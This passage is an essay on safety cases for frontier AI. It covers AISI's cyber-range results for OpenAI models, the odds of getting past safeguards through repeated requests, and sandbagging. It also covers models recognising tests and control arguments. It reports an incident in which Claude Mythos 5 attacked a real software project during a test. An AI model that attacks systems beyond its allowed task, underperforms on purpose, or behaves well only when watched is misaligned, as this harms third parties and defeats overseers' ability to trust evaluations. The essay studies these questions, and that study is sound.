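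They also list eight defeaters. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly, governments may keep some methods of attack secret, and a developer loses money by shutting down its own model. They suggest answers to some and leave others for a fuller case. Under Assurance 2.0, a developer that copied the template unchanged would have an unsupported top claim.

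### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the hardest range

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

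On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the first two successes, both by OpenAI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs (an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth) |
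| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. Even so, they mean that a developer could no longer base a safety case solely on the model being unable to carry out such an attack.

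The template's claim would almost certainly have been false even for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside review, gives Sol average success rates of 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Such a model could almost certainly raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. OpenAI could have defended only the narrower claim that Sol, without human help, doesn't break into a network as well defended as Zero Energy.

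That claim covers one model with particular tools and a particular budget, attacking one network. It also depends on the number of attempts. A model that would succeed in 5% of its runs would still have a 54% chance of failing 12 times in a row. At $50 a run, an attacker could pay $5,000 for 100 runs and have a 99% chance of at least one success. A dozen failures are therefore good evidence that a model doesn't succeed regularly, but weak evidence that a patient attacker couldn't use it.

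The move from Sol to GPT-6 Astra also shows that scores on short tasks can be a poor predictor of success in a long attack. In Irregular's tests, average success in simulated network attacks rose only from 94% to 100%, but Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy, where Sol never had. One possible reason is that errors compound over many steps. The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that got each step right 94% of the time and couldn't retry would finish the whole attack in 14% of runs, and at 99% a step it would finish in 72%. Real models can retry, so this is only an illustration. Goemans and colleagues had listed the problem among their defeaters, warning that combined scores might not represent everything a model can do.

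Irregular also reported that the capabilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. This may be compatible with AISI's result, since the targets differed and AISI's network had no defenders. But a developer could easily have turned Irregular's careful report of what it saw into a claim about what the model can't do, and AISI's result would then have been a serious objection to that claim.

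### How soon the claim expires

A true claim about GPT-5.6 Sol stays true when OpenAI releases a better model, but it doesn't apply to the new one, just as a case for the old pump doesn't cover a pump with new software. The more general assurance that no available model could do this did expire. The first completed attack on a hardened network came about eight months after the first on a weakly defended one. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

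A model can also improve without changing its name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes AISI's tests of a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. It also broke into a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had broken into. A safety case for "Claude Mythos Preview" would need to specify the exact version, because its evidence could be out of date even if the model's name hadn't changed.

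METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year. A developer that wanted a one-year deployment window would have to argue that its model would remain safe even if attackers could combine it with much more capable ones. METR also reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, so a developer's tests for a new safety case may be less informative than its tests for the old one.

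### From inability to safeguards

OpenAI's statements show a developer giving up an inability argument. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", but before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI did not say that Astra had reached the threshold, but a developer can't claim inability without ruling it out.

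The argument then has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors them more broadly. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the refusals support a trustworthiness argument and the monitoring supports a control argument.

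If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person who finds a request that works can repeat or share it. Monitoring might catch the person trying, so the developer's safety case has to include evidence about how quickly that happens and what happens next.

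OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment check, which assesses how far the model behaves as its developers intend and can block even internal use. The report lists many measures, but readers still have to work out whether together they make the remaining risk acceptable. A safety case would add an explicit argument connecting them.

Anthropic has published a 104-page risk report organised by type of catastrophe. A critic suggested that such reports include a section listing the risks they leave out and explaining why. Without one, readers can't tell whether a company dismissed a risk or never thought of it.

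### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. Goemans and colleagues call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and in 2024 they thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main safeguard is to train the model further on examples of the task, which should bring out any hidden ability. They accept that this could fail, for instance if the examples were poorly suited to the model.

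By late 2026 the worry that models behave differently when they know they are being tested was much less hypothetical. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In October AISI published a study of an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate may therefore overstate how much better they would behave outside a test.

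If a model recognises a test, that undermines the evidence because it casts doubt on what the whole test measures, as a faulty balance would for the pump. Running the same test a thousand more times wouldn't help if the model recognised it every time. Recognising a test doesn't prove, however, that the model is hiding anything.

GPT-6 Astra can't have broken into Zero Energy by pretending to be capable, so its success is strong evidence of ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to do the task or may not have tried. A developer making an inability argument relies on failures, so it has to rule out the possibility that the model didn't try. For a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to rule out the possibility that the model behaved well because it knew someone was watching.

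In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt notes that third parties know too little about how companies train their models to rule out strong sandbagging with much confidence. An inspector would need training records as well as test results to assess that possibility.

### Contextual doubt

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template. It expands the branch about novel attacks with an invented target that requires the developer to detect any new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The target allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. A side-claim is that no time is lost between these stages.

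The fragment has seven parts that need a probability, so to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each part. Barrett and colleagues think that would be extremely difficult, especially for the prediction that executives will shut down a profitable product. They used the two rules for combining doubts that Bloomfield and Rushby later stopped recommending. The newer method would make little difference here, because detection, revision and shutdown happen in sequence and the developer would still multiply their probabilities.

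Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 copies of a small language model, playing different experts, how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the possibility that a scheming model could get past the further training. If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about one in 3,700. This figure shows how much work the template leaves to the developer. It is not the chance that a real case is sound, because the language model was weak even then and they expected developers to deal with most of the defeaters before deployment.

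Bloomfield and Rushby sorted residual doubts into doubts about the logic of a case, about its evidence, and about reasoning that is valid but doesn't fit the situation. Barrett and colleagues propose a fourth category, "contextual doubt", for things outside the developer's control that affect whether the system is safe, such as the defences of other people's networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience. The same model could be safe enough to sell if most companies had fixed their weaknesses and too dangerous if they hadn't.

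Contextual doubt can restart the regress. The developer can't foresee every novel attack, so it promises to monitor for them, but it can't be sure that its monitoring will detect something new. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the remaining doubt before accepting it, which means estimating the harm from attacks that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that society can recover from any kind of attack. This reduces the need to predict attacks, but someone still has to show that hospitals and power companies can recover.

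Fast attacks make the problem worse. If an attacker could repeat GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on real networks, they could finish 31 attacks in a row within the seven days that Barrett and colleagues' example allows. An emergency plan that is quick for a large company can therefore still be too slow.

### Updating the case automatically

Carmen Cârlan and colleagues have proposed a "dynamic safety case management system" for frontier AI, in which software helps developers keep a case consistent with new information. Lee and colleagues build on the idea by linking claims to measurements that arrive continuously. This could help a company that builds its product on another company's model, because an unannounced update to the model might otherwise make its safety case out of date before anyone there knew.

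For cyberattacks, such a system would need indicators that change before anyone suffers harm, such as results on cyber ranges, rather than a count of real attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. If OpenAI had tied a claim about hardened networks to that range, those successes would have reopened the claim well before GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, a harder range.

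The indicator would work only while the range still distinguished between models. Once every new model completes The Last Ones, someone has to build a harder range and decide what score should count as a warning. Software can then apply that rule, but it can't determine whether the new range resembles the networks that attackers will choose.

### The dispute over whether the format suits AI

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition at York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the practice. They mainly object that most of this work concentrates on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. An AI developer should likewise justify its choice of training data and methods and keep records through to the model's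 retirement.

They illustrate this with the danger of a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer could remove relevant material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add safeguards, and then have a named person accept the risk that remains. Each measure goes into the argument along with the evidence for it. They also find a technical fault in the cyber template, where evidence supports the claim about novel attacks without an argument to connect them.

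The criticism is fair about emphasis, though Clymer and colleagues did say that their method could extend to decisions about training, and Goemans and colleagues included monitoring after release. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can explain why a wing holds, whereas developers can't explain in comparable detail why a large model behaves as it does. A record of careful training decisions is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave, and developers have to rely more on tests. Even so, evidence from training would be especially valuable now that models recognise tests, because a model's behaviour during a test can't change whether dangerous material was removed from its training data.

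In a 2025 paper that Feakins and colleagues quote, Dillon Bowen and colleagues object instead that evaluators need to confirm only "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". They want companies to report test results both with and without safeguards. Feakins and colleagues reply that Bowen and colleagues misread the Ministry of Defence, whose officials keep reassessing equipment until it goes out of service.

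That reply is right about good practice, and Bowen and colleagues are right about the temptation, as the Nimrod case showed. Their proposal is useful whatever one thinks of safety cases. Judging the risk requires both AISI's results without safeguards, which show how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed, and OpenAI's refusal rate, which gives some idea of how often they might fail.

Greenblatt would have companies publish risk reports instead of focusing on safety cases. A risk report would collect the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents and interviews with staff, and outside experts would review it. He thinks asking researchers to write a safety case encourages them to argue that the model is safe. The effect would be worse at a company that was going to release the model anyway.

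Greenblatt considers the objection that risk reports let developers off too lightly. When evidence is scarce, a safety case leads to the conclusion that developers can't show the model is safe, while a risk report may lead to the conclusion that nobody has shown it is dangerous. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he expects companies to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would be enough to make anyone stop.

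The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Greenblatt would let a developer include a safety case in its risk report so that others could criticise it, and he wants developers to announce when they can no longer make a convincing one. OpenAI's admission that it couldn't rule out the Critical level comes close to such an announcement. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a "risk case" against each safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Safety engineers do intend this, but a company's own staff would still be under pressure to reach a favourable conclusion.

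A further objection is that safety cases come from industries where the main difficulty is complexity. An aircraft has many parts, but engineers understand each one, and none of them is adversarial. With frontier AI, some users will search for weaknesses, and the model itself might work against its developers. Average failure rates are then a poor guide to safety, since an attacker picks the request most likely to succeed. Engineers have tried to adapt safety cases to security, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security have mostly developed as separate fields.

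The control arguments of Clymer and colleagues already allowed for adversaries. The developer assumes that some users and models will pursue their best plan for causing a catastrophe, and a team of testers tries to carry out such plans. A structured argument can include that assumption as easily as any other, but it is difficult to show that the testers are as resourceful as the users and models they stand in for. AISI's results suggest that this gets harder with each new model.

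In 2025, Habli, Hawkins and other researchers at York proposed a broader alternative, the BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"). It covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and applies to the whole system in its setting, including the people who use it. This addresses the criticism that AI safety cases cover only the model, but it also means the developer has more to justify. A hospital that used GPT-6.2 Astra to schedule infusions would have to consider its own staff and network as well as the model, and its safety case would depend on records that only OpenAI holds.
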